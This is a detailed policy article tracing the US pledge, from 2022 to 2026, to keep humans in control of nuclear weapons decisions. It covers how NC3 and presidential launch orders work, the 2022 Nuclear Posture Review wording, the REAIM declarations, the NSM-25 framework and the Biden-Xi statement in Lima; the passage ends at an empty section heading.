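# The US pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions, 2022 to 2026

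## How a US nuclear order is given and where software enters it

In 2022 the United States pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed a narrower principle, human control over the decision itself. The Biden administration has since left office, and the US military has taken up AI for much of its other work. The Trump administration restated the pledge in May 2026, in altered wording. Whether the pledge covers AI that informs the president's decision, as well as AI that would carry it out, is disputed.

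An order for "nuclear employment", the official term for using nuclear weapons, travels through a network that the Pentagon calls nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The network consists of the sensors, centres, links and procedures that detect an attack and carry a presidential order to the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the demand on the network as "always/never", meaning that a president's order must always get through and no weapon may ever go off without one. These two requirements are in tension. Automation mostly helps orders get through, while most of the steps that require a person to act help prevent a weapon from going off without an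 order.

### Who can give the order

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study of launch authority, traces this "sole authority" largely to policy tradition. A 1948 National Security Council paper left the decision to the president, and the Pentagon reaffirmed the arrangement in 2024. The Congressional Research Service, in a companion paper on launch authority, derives the authority from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. According to a Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) paper, neither domestic nor international law specifically addresses the authority to use nuclear weapons.

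The president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear strike, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

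Knight-Boyle also points out how few people could have such doubts. Senior officers at the command centre and the head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces, would know enough to question an order. A missile crew underground would know almost nothing about why the order came. So the chain includes many humans, but very few of them could judge whether anyone should use the weapons at all.

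### From a heat signature to the president

The hardest case for the system is a missile attack already on its way. Missiles launched from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, according to the Congressional Research Service, and missiles from submarines closer to the coast might take half that. To fire back before the attack damages its forces or its command system, the United States would have to detect the attack, decide how to respond and launch within that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

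The first warning comes from the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System, which watch the Earth's surface for the heat of large rocket engines and send what they detect to ground stations for processing. The stations send the results directly to STRATCOM in Omaha, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace warning command in Colorado Springs. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing warning systems as semi-automated. The technology handles detection and tracking, and human operators interpret the results.

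Radars then provide a second source. Five sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, can detect a long-range missile about 3,000 miles away. According to Knight-Boyle, that is roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missile came from. The Pentagon calls this use of two independent sources that work on different physical principles "dual phenomenology". It requires both because technical faults have caused several false alarms, and a fault in an infrared sensor is unlikely to occur in a radar at the same time.

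A president could be on the phone within minutes of a launch, before the missile is in range of any radar, and could order a strike based on satellite evidence alone.

People on the warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM assess the event and report it to their commanders, with an initial statement of how confident they are that it is an attack. They weigh the sensor data alongside other intelligence, and an existing crisis with the suspected attacker makes a call to the president more likely. General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that increasingly senior people join the process until the president does. In a massive surprise attack, the officers in charge would probably skip most of those steps and bring in the president immediately. Even then they would not be certain. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that confidence in a warning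 can be very high but that there is "almost no such thing as absolute certainty".

The command centre in the Pentagon reaches the president through the White House Military Office, which makes the secure connection. The president may be in the bunker under the White House, on an aircraft or in a car. The STRATCOM commander would probably brief on the strike options, and the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would add their views if the president wanted them. Any of these advisers might be out of reach, and the president can ignore them all. When the discussion turns to strike options, it becomes a formal "nuclear decision conference", run by an officer at the command centre. At this stage people are talking over secure links, and the information they discuss comes from the sensors and the teams that read them.

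### From the choice to the launch

The options are in a "black book" inside the briefcase that a military aide carries near the president at all times. President Jimmy Carter complained that the original war plans were too dense for a quick decision, and planners cut them to a short list that a former aide to President Bill Clinton compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. People develop the options slowly. The president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve, the defence secretary and the chairman turn it into more detailed instructions, and military planners pick targets and match weapons to them. Lawyers check the results against the law of armed conflict.

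The president can also do nothing, wait for the missiles to land, or ask for an option that is not in the book. STRATCOM calls the last of these adaptive planning. Its staff can put together a new strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but a crisis would leave no time to build one with hundreds of weapons for entirely new objectives, partly because lawyers and planners at several offices still have to review it. Kehler says that STRATCOM has worked for decades to shorten the process, which is an obvious place to use software.

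The president then authenticates the order by reading out a code from a card, known as the "biscuit", and the command centre checks it. A machine at the National Security Agency generates the code daily. The code only proves that the speaker is the president and does not launch any weapons.

Staff at the command centre then convert the order into an emergency action message, an encrypted text of reportedly about 150 characters. It contains the chosen plan, the time of launch, authentication codes, and further codes that unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle estimates that this could take one minute, with the message reaching the crews seconds later. If an attack had destroyed the fixed command centres, aircraft would take over. (Accounts of the E-4B, the main airborne command post, differ: Cortino and Murphy have one in the air at all times, Knight-Boyle has one ready to take off within minutes.)

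The crews open their safes and compare the codes in the message with those on a sealed card. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers. A crew enters the number of the strike plan, and the launch computers switch the missiles from their peacetime targets in the open ocean to the targets in the plan. At the set time, both officers in a crew turn their keys, which counts as one "vote" to launch. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would still launch if the other three crews refused. The missiles could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order. On a submarine, the launch reportedly takes four people, and the missiles would be ready after about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm either kind of missile in flight.

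Those key turns are the plainest example of what US law calls "positive human actions", deliberate acts that an order requires to go forward. They guard well against a launch that no president ordered, but they do not protect against an order based on a mistaken warning, because the crew cannot check the warning.

How tight the deadline is remains disputed. Missile submarines might well survive an attack, and bombers can leave their bases early, so a president could decide to wait. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts nonetheless see the Cold War system as built for prompt launch, and want to remove that option because haste could start a war by accident. Others reply that a president would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. If the president starts the process without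 an incoming attack, the steps are much the same but there is no deadline. Kehler expects officers would use the time to ask why.

### In, on and out of the loop

The Pentagon adopted its definition of a human in the loop in 2012, for weapons in general. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* gives the definition as a system that must "require human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". When a human is *on* the loop, the system selects and attacks targets by itself, but the human supervises it and can stop it. When the human is *out* of the loop, the system runs without anyone to authorize its attacks or supervise it.

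If the person does nothing, a system with a human in the loop stops and waits, while a system with a human on the loop carries on.

By that test, the president and the launch crews are in the loop today. Satellite detection is closer to the second arrangement because the data flow whether or not anyone approves, though a detection alone does nothing irreversible. But the definition fits the nuclear case poorly. It concerns one weapon and its target, while a nuclear order results from a chain of steps, each feeding the next. A president can be fully in the loop for the order even when software has assembled the information behind it. Cortino and Murphy write that the US government itself, in a response for a 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons, argued that "human in the loop" obscures how little human interaction many weapons in common use already involve. The nuclear-armed states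 also haven't agreed on any definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Warning, decision support and execution

AI in *warning* would help establish whether an attack is happening. Agahi writes that it could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, combine data from many sensors faster than analysts can, and spot readings that point to a broken sensor. She adds that deciding whether a detected launch is a genuine threat takes political and military context that an AI system may lack.

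*Decision support* is software that sorts data, assesses threats or drafts options for people who then decide. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on Biden's National Security Council, gives examples in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview. Software might identify targets that matter little for the president's political aim or that other weapons have already destroyed. It might also combine intelligence a few minutes faster than people could, which matters a lot in this setting. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) lists adaptive targeting as a separate subsystem, alongside warning and decision support. As long as a person still picks the strike, adaptive targeting raises the same question as decision support.

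In *execution*, AI would transmit, verify or carry out an order. Vaddi imagines a scenario in which the president approves one option and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and hit their targets without further approval. No US nuclear delivery system works like this now. His fellow guest Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, said he would be comfortable with a firm line against fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future.

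There is much less agreement about the first two roles. McGuire calls "no AI in NC3" a garbled version of US policy and "profoundly wrong". He thinks AI belongs throughout the network and that the restriction applies to the decision to use the weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* focuses on the concern that AI across the network may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. McGuire's reading fits the sentence that Biden and Xi affirmed, but it is harder to reconcile with the 2022 US pledge, which includes "informing" as well as "executing".

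The Pentagon assigns five functions to nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). Three of them (monitoring the situation, planning, and decision-making) inform the president's choice. Force direction carries out the choice, and force management keeps the weapons and crews ready. If the word "informing" in the pledge includes those first three functions, the pledge covers most of the network.

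Automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). The Pentagon seems to be in no great hurry to add more for now. Experts told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear uses were a lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The one nuclear example they gave was cybersecurity for NC3, which falls outside the three roles but protects the systems used in all of them.

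### Four kinds of commitment

A promise about human control can take several legal forms, and the form determines who has to obey it and who can end it.

Declaratory policy is what a government says publicly about when and how it would use nuclear weapons. The 2022 pledge was declaratory policy. It binds only politically, and an administration can end it by stating a different policy. An administration can also stop repeating the pledge, which leaves outsiders to guess whether the policy has changed.

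Executive branch officials must follow a presidential directive, which stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office. Knight-Boyle explains that each new president either keeps the predecessor's guidance on nuclear employment or issues a new version. Replacing it does not require a vote in Congress. The guidance is classified, but the law requires the Pentagon to send Congress an unclassified description of any new version.

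A statute binds the president too, and only another statute can repeal it. Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year and has to repeat some of its provisions in each new act. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes how Congress moved one of these, a minimum number of land-based missiles, into Title 10 of the US Code, the permanent law on the armed forces, where it stays until Congress changes it. A statute that declares what US policy "should" be is much harder for a court or an inspector to apply than one that forbids something.

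A joint statement with another state puts a second government on record but has little other legal effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that nonbinding political commitments may not need any action by the Senate. Vaddi, who worked in the White House that sought the statement with China, would not call it an agreement, but he counts it as a win that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting. Because such a statement is nonbinding, it has no withdrawal procedure. Either side can drop it by ceasing to act on it, and the other may not find out. As of November 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not tell whether the United States or China had taken any steps in line with their joint statement.

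## Writing the pledge, 2021 to 2022

The Nuclear Posture Review (NPR) is the Pentagon's public review of nuclear policy. The last edition before the pledge, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), does not mention AI or promise to keep a human in the loop. The only autonomous weapon it mentions is a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo, which it lists among Russia's new systems.

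Trump administration officials said in 2026 that the 2018 declaratory policy still serves. Under that policy, the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include a major non-nuclear attack on civilians, infrastructure or the nuclear command system. It would not use them against non-nuclear states that comply with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The passage setting out this policy does not address how a president decides to use nuclear weapons or how the order is transmitted, so an official can endorse the policy without either keeping or dropping the later pledge.

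In 2018, the Pentagon wrote about control only to describe existing practice. It said that land-based missiles were "under constant control" and that any decision to use nuclear weapons "would follow a deliberative process", to rebut the charge that the missiles are on a hair trigger. It also planned to adopt new technology for displaying and analysing data in the command system, to "improve support for Presidential decision making", but set no condition about the role of people.

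### A commission asks for a public statement

The push to put the practice in writing came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The commission was otherwise enthusiastic about military AI. Breaking Defense (2019), a military news site, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the commission's November 2019 interim report. Some commanders were warier and had said publicly that they were reluctant to trust AI, especially with anything nuclear.

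The final report came out in the first week of March 2021, judging by a panel discussion that CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, held that week. The commission still opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure that such weapons were safe and lawful, but it made an exception for nuclear weapons. The first recommendation in NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the final report, was that the government publicly affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The commission wanted the next NPR to include this affirmation and Washington to press Russia and China for the same.

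The commission called this "existing U.S. policy" on fairly thin evidence. It cited one line from a 2020 Pentagon handbook, which states that a decision to use nuclear weapons requires the president's explicit authorization. This implies a human decision, because the president is a person, but the line is about who holds the authority and may not have been written with machines in mind.

Everyone in Washington already took human control of nuclear weapons decisions for granted, but the commission argued that a statement would calm rivals who feared an AI-enabled surprise attack and might encourage them to make the same promise. It conceded that nobody could verify such promises. It thought they could still help because the situation was a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which states would have less reason to build risky automated command systems if they were confident that others weren't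 building them.

The commission was describing something closer to what game theorists call an assurance game, where each side prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other to show restraint too. A pledge has a better chance in a game like that than in a true prisoner's dilemma, where reassurance changes nothing because each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. But the other side still has to believe the pledge, and nobody can check this one.

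The commission also admitted in a footnote that some leaders might automate for reasons unrelated to their rivals, because they trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order. Chris McGuire, who worked with the commission before moving to the White House, told ChinaTalk that this explains Russia's Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union built to retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. American officers are trained to follow a valid order and the government expects them to do so, so the United States has little to gain from automating the chain of command. If he is right, Washington gave up very little by making the pledge, and Moscow would give up more by making the same one.

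The commission's proposal was also narrower than what the Biden administration eventually wrote, because it covered only the authorization. In another footnote, the commission accepted that AI should help with early warning, launch detection and merging data from several sensors, partly because this might eliminate false alarms.

### From the White House to the published texts

McGuire took the idea with him. He told ChinaTalk that in mid-2021 he suggested the government state that it would not use AI for nuclear decision-making. He remembers Pentagon officials finding this odd and asking why anyone would do such a thing. He said the language "slipped into the review almost because they had bigger fish to fry".

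In the same interview, Pranay Vaddi, the former National Security Council official, describes a more deliberate process. He says the people who drafted the review and the leaders who approved it wanted some language about AI. He agrees that most nuclear specialists had other worries, such as late and expensive modernization programmes, and did not see why AI changed anything. The two accounts are compatible if a few people wanted the sentence and nobody else cared enough to object. Both men were recalling events from years earlier, and Vaddi says McGuire was more involved at the time. Neither explains how a proposal about the decision to use nuclear weapons came to cover the information behind that decision as well.

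*Biden Policy Allows First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Kimball, 2022) reports that on 28 March 2022 the White House announced it had sent Congress the classified National Defense Strategy, which officials said included the NPR. The public did not see an NPR until October, after two other texts had appeared. Vaddi recalls Britain and France adopting versions of the American commitment "later that year", but Britain made its commitment public before the United States did. His order of events would be right if the classified NPR already contained the commitment, which seems likely, though outsiders can't check.

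Britain published its commitment in June 2022, in its defence AI strategy. The government promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons" would continue at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", as quoted by the Arms Control Association. It encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar promise. The wording allows for AI in the nuclear force, and "political" suggests that control must rest with the political leadership, not just with any member of the military. The promise refers to control of the weapons, and it is unclear whether it also covers the information that reaches a prime minister.

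The three Western nuclear powers, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, then took a joint position to the NPT Review Conference, the periodic meeting of the treaty's parties, which met in New York that August. Their paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, dated 29 July 2022, begins by reaffirming a January statement, which Russia and China had also joined, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In the clause that the Arms Control Association quotes, the three governments pledged to "maintain human control and involvement" in any action critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons.

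Most of the American pledge is already there, including the word "informing", which neither the commission nor the British strategy had used. "Sovereign decisions" replaces any mention of a president, presumably because three governments with different procedures had to sign. The larger difference is that it promises "human control and involvement", while the American pledge promises a human in the loop. An officer who approves whatever a machine recommends is in the loop but has little control, so the version shared with allies reads as the more demanding of the two that the United States published within three months.

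### The sentence of October 2022

The public NPR came out in October together with the National Defense Strategy and a review of missile defence. (The announcement, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Department of Defense Releases its 2022 Strategic Reviews* (2022), now carries a notice that it belongs to a "historical collection" and may be outdated. The notice is about old web pages and withdraws nothing.)

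The pledge is a single sentence on page 13 of the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*: "In all cases, the United States will maintain a human 'in the loop' for ..."

The Pentagon put the pledge at the end of a paragraph about unintended escalation, meaning the accidental or unauthorized use of a weapon. The same paragraph covers the alert status of the missiles, the safeguards against a mistaken launch and the reliability of the warning sensors. The review's "Declaratory Policy" passage, four pages earlier, does not include the pledge. The pledge is still declaratory policy in the wider sense of the term, but the Pentagon grouped it with safety measures.

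Neither the sentence nor the paragraph mentions AI. Vaddi and McGuire both treat the pledge as being about AI, which is where the idea came from, but the wording would apply equally to a simple automatic switch.

The words "in all cases" follow a passage in which the Pentagon wrote that a president would have time for full deliberation "in the most plausible scenarios", and that the United States can launch during an attack but does not rely on doing so. The phrase extends the pledge to implausible scenarios too, including a surprise attack that leaves the president a few minutes. Read literally, the pledge also rules out an American version of Perimeter, since it makes no exception for a destroyed government. McGuire took a less strict view, telling ChinaTalk that "all bets are off" once nuclear weapons start flying, and that AI might then make decisions about further use, though never the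 first decision to use them.

The phrase covers every scenario, but it can't bind a later government. CNAS (2023) called the commitment a valuable first step and warned that such promises depend on time and circumstance. The US military saw no need for AI-enabled nuclear weapons, partly because it did not see other nuclear powers building them. If a rival did start building them, the pledge would come under pressure just when it mattered, which is the other side of the commission's assurance game.

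The Pentagon put the words "in the loop" in quotation marks but did not define them in the pledge. Its 2012 definition, written for weapons in general, is little help to an officer assessing a missile warning. The pledge's wording allows both a loose reading, in which someone only has to look at a machine's threat assessment and pass it on, and a strict one, in which that person needs the time, data and authority to reach a different conclusion. It also requires only "a human", without specifying a rank. A future administration could remove many people from the chain and still keep the pledge as written.

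The vaguest word in the pledge is "critical". In ordinary English, detecting the heat of a missile launch is critical to informing the president, because without it the command centre might have no reason to call. But satellites do this without human approval, and launch computers retarget the missiles by themselves once a crew has entered the plan. If every such step needed separate human approval, the United States was already breaking the pledge on the day it was published.

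So the drafters must have meant something narrower. My best guess is that they meant the points at which a person already judges or authorizes something: when the warning teams state their confidence, when the president chooses, and when the launch crews turn the keys.

 The review contains no list of critical actions, however, and gives nobody the job of drawing one up. The category could also shrink over time. If software took over one of these judgments and performed well for years, officials might come to see the step as routine. (The Trump administration's 2026 wording leaves out "all actions critical to" altogether.)

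The words "informing and executing" make the pledge much broader than the commission's recommendation. A missile warning plainly informs the president's decision, but it is unclear which earlier steps also count, because the pledge sets no limit. Planners write the strike options long before a crisis, and those options shape the choice as much as any sensor does, as does intelligence about whether a rival is preparing for war.

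The pledge doesn't keep AI out of this stage either. Nine pages after it, the U.S. Department of Defense listed "advanced decision support technology" among its planned improvements to the command system, much as it had in 2018. The two passages are consistent if keeping a human in the loop allows software to sort and recommend while a person judges the result. Nothing in the review suggests that the department meant people must do the sorting themselves.

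As worded, the pledge requires a human in the loop for the actions that inform and carry out the decision, but not for the decision itself. The decision is human only because the sentence says it is made "by the President". The pledge therefore only implies the commission's central point, that no machine may authorize nuclear use.

The phrase "initiate and terminate" covers the beginning and end of nuclear use but does not clearly cover the decisions in between. If each new strike counts as initiating, the pledge covers a whole war, but if only the first does, it leaves out the later decisions that McGuire expects commanders or machines to make. Neither he nor Vaddi tries to explain "terminate," which is the harder term to explain. Nobody can recall a missile in flight, so stopping would mean cancelling strikes that have not yet begun or turning bombers around. The drafters probably wanted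 the president to control the end of a nuclear war as well as its start. Taken literally, though, "terminate" could require a person's approval before an automatic safeguard halts a strike, which would be odd in a sentence about preventing accidents.

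## From a US statement to a directive, a statute and an agreement with China, 2023 to January 2025

The October 2022 pledge committed only the United States, and only as long as an administration chose to keep it. In its last two years, the Biden administration tried to persuade other states to make the same promise and turned the pledge into an order to its own agencies. Congress also wrote a version. The wording changed at almost every step, and the part of the nuclear decision chain it covered often changed too.

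### The political declaration of 2023

The State Department first sought other states' support for the pledge on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Bonnie Jenkins, the department's senior arms control official, presented a "political declaration" for them to join. It had 12 points, none legally binding, according to an AP report in The Independent. One point was that states should keep "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing" their sovereign decisions about using nuclear weapons, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*.

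The department took this almost word for word from the paper that the United States, Britain and France had submitted to the NPT Review Conference in 2022. The American NPR would have been awkward to copy, since it refers to "the President". As a result, Washington recommended "control and involvement" to other states but promised only a human in the loop in its own policy. The declaration also uses the weaker "should", where the three allies had written that they "will" maintain control.

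No other state publicly signed. In a press release the same day, *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), the Arms Control Association called the declaration a positive signal but an inadequate answer to the dangers of autonomous weapons.

The State Department then negotiated a new version. Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed it, according to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023). The text is usually dated 9 November, as in the entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies (*Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, 2023). By March 2024 it had more than 50 signatories. The November version has ten measures and omits the nuclear clause.

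The best public explanation comes from Michael Depp, then a researcher at CNAS. In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), he writes that many of the signatories did not want to "legitimize, in their view, nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them". This is plausible, because a government that wants to abolish nuclear weapons has reason not to sign rules for using them. But Depp names no states and cites no negotiator, and he makes at least one mistake about the other changes. He writes that the new version dropped a commitment to keep discussing implementation, but the endorsing states still promise to "pursue continued discussions". Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who worked on the declaration, and Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, go through the November text paragraph by paragraph without mentioning nuclear weapons.

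The rest of the declaration has some bearing on nuclear command. Its measures apply to "military AI capabilities", which Steene and Jenks explain include decision support for defence leaders at every level. So the endorsing states committed to senior oversight of high-consequence systems, training against automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it) and safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. None of these measures requires a person to approve any particular step.

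Depp thought that losing the clause would make little difference to US policy, because the NPR already contained the American commitment, but that it would be a loss internationally. He urged the US government to take the "orphaned" provision, as he called it, to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and expected Russia in particular to resist.

### The clause returns in Seoul

The clause came back at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, where governments adopted a "Blueprint for Action", published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*. In its fifth paragraph they called it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement, in the same words as the February 2023 draft, and added a rider: "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". The rider meets the objection that Depp described, because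 a state can endorse the clause without accepting that anyone should have nuclear weapons, and this is presumably why the clause survived this time.

Two news reports, AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) and GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024), shortened the quotation and made the clause look broader than it was, as if human control extended to "all actions" concerning nuclear use. The full clause covers only actions *critical to informing and executing decisions*, and "critical" is as vague here as it was in the NPR. The blueprint is also not legally binding.

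About 60 of the nearly 100 countries at the summit endorsed the blueprint, and RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, later put the number at more than 60. According to the Arms Control Association, they included four nuclear-armed states: the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. Pakistan was the new one, since six months earlier Depp had listed it, with India and Israel, among the nuclear-armed states that had made no statement about human control. China took part in the summit but did not endorse the blueprint.

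### A ban inside the executive branch

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which directed national security agencies to adopt AI faster and under common rules, with the emphasis on speed. In a speech introducing the memorandum, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the country had to outpace its rivals in putting AI to use (Liang 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, in the Arms Control Association's magazine).

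The published text of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has no clause about decisions to use nuclear weapons, though there is also a classified annex. Biden instead ordered a companion document that would, among other things, list the AI activities too risky to permit. The administration released that document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), on the same day as the memorandum.

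The framework prohibits nine uses of AI. Several concern civil liberties, such as tracking people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights. The nuclear clause comes last. Agencies may not use AI "with the intent or purpose to" do the following:

- "Remove a human 'in the loop' for actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to "initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment".

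This wording turns the NPR's promise to keep humans in control into a ban on removing that control. It also mentions AI, which the NPR sentence did not. "Initiate and terminate" has become "initiate or terminate", which removes any suggestion that a decision has to do both. "In all cases" has been dropped, but that probably matters little, since a ban without exceptions applies in all cases.

The words about intent matter more. Suppose STRATCOM bought software to combine sensor data, and over the years its warning teams came to pass on the software's assessments unchecked. Human judgment would be gone, but nobody would have used AI for the purpose of removing it. The verb "remove" is a second weak point, because it applies only where a person already does the job. If engineers added an automated step to the network that no person had ever performed, they would not be removing anyone.

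Still, this was the strongest form the pledge took under Biden. The Pentagon had to obey it, whereas it could have treated a sentence in a policy review as a description of current practice. The clause also has no built-in exception, unlike the framework's ban on using AI to estimate civilian casualties, which does not apply if the agency has tested the system rigorously and trained people oversee it. Liang also points out that agencies could not get a waiver for any prohibited use.

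Agencies could get waivers for other safeguards, however. The framework separately defines "high-impact" AI as systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that could seriously endanger national security, among other things. Software that assesses a missile warning would presumably qualify. Before using such a system, an agency has to test it under realistic conditions, train its operators in how it fails and have a process to prevent overreliance on it. But the agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if meeting them would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The Pentagon could therefore skip the testing and training that help a person use the system well, even though it could never take that person out of the loop.

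Enforcement was entirely internal. The White House stated in a footnote that the framework gives nobody a right to sue the government over a breach. The Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, made up of the second-ranking officials of the main departments, could amend the framework, so it could have deleted the nuclear clause without the president's signature. The American Civil Liberties Union, quoted by Liang, complained that the policy lacked independent oversight and mostly left agencies to decide how to reduce risks.

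The rules have another gap, though probably a small one. The White House excluded the Executive Office of the President from the "covered agencies". The rules may therefore not apply to the White House Military Office, which sets up the secure connection between the president and the command centre, but they do cover the systems at the Pentagon's end.

### One sentence in Lima

Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. It was their last meeting before Biden left office.

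American officials had worked for "a couple of years" to get a Chinese statement on this subject, former National Security Council official Pranay Vaddi told ChinaTalk. The two countries' presidents agreed to work on AI risk when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, and their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. But GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any talks on nuclear arms, and the refusal in Seoul followed.

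In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan what had changed China's mind since Seoul. Sullivan said he could not speak for Beijing, according to the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). When pressed, he replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," and left the reporters to "fill in the gaps".

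China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which had a clause about informing and executing decisions on nuclear weapons, and two months later accepted a sentence about only the decision to use them. The broader wording may have been the obstacle. But the blueprint covered much besides nuclear weapons, and Beijing may have preferred to deal with Washington directly.

The two governments published separate accounts rather than a joint document. The White House released *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). A few hours later, the ministry added a longer commentary by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

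| Account | Nuclear weapons | AI in the military |
|---|---|---|
| White House readout, 16 November | The leaders "affirmed" a need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The leaders stressed weighing the risks carefully and developing the technology in a "prudent and responsible manner" |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, readout, 17 November, 08:28 | The presidents "stressed" this need, with the rest identical | No sentence on this |
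| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, spokesperson's overview, 17 November, 12:04 | The presidents "affirmed the need", with the rest identical | Almost the same as the US readout, under the heading of "common understandings" |

The difference between "affirmed" and "stressed" probably means nothing. In the Chinese-language report by Han and Yang for the state news agency Xinhua, the nuclear passage ends a long sentence about AI governance and means that the two sides *should* keep the decision under human control. The missing sentence on military AI is a bigger difference, but the spokesperson supplied it the same day.

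The nuclear sentence does not mention AI in any of the three accounts. It gets its meaning from the sentences around it, which are all about AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a short English report, made this explicit by adding "instead of AI" after "human control".

### What the Lima sentence leaves out

The NPR sentence covers the actions that inform the president's decision and the actions that carry it out, while the Lima sentence covers the decision itself. The decision would still be under human control in the ordinary sense if software judged that missiles were on their way, drafted the options and recommended one, and a leader then chose it. The same would be true if, after the decision, software transmitted the order and fired the missiles with no crew involved. A Chinese or American official could defend either arrangement as consistent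 with the Lima sentence, but an American official would have trouble reconciling either with the NPR.

Vaddi made the same comparison, calling the Lima text "much simpler" and "less expansive". The text also has no equivalent of "in all cases" or "initiate and terminate", so it does not address whether a machine may order retaliation after an attack has killed the leadership.

The Lima sentence is clearer than the NPR in one respect, because Biden and Xi affirmed that the decision to use nuclear weapons belongs to a human, which the NPR only implies. The National Security Commission on AI had proposed something close to this in 2021, when it urged Washington to seek the same promise from Beijing and Moscow. Three years later Washington had such a promise from Beijing but not from Moscow.

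Some accounts did not clearly distinguish the two commitments. Liang wrote that Biden and Xi had "renewed their commitment to the human-in-the-loop principle". Neither readout has the phrase, and NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that China was making the promise for the first time, so it could not have been renewing it.

### A first step or a free gesture

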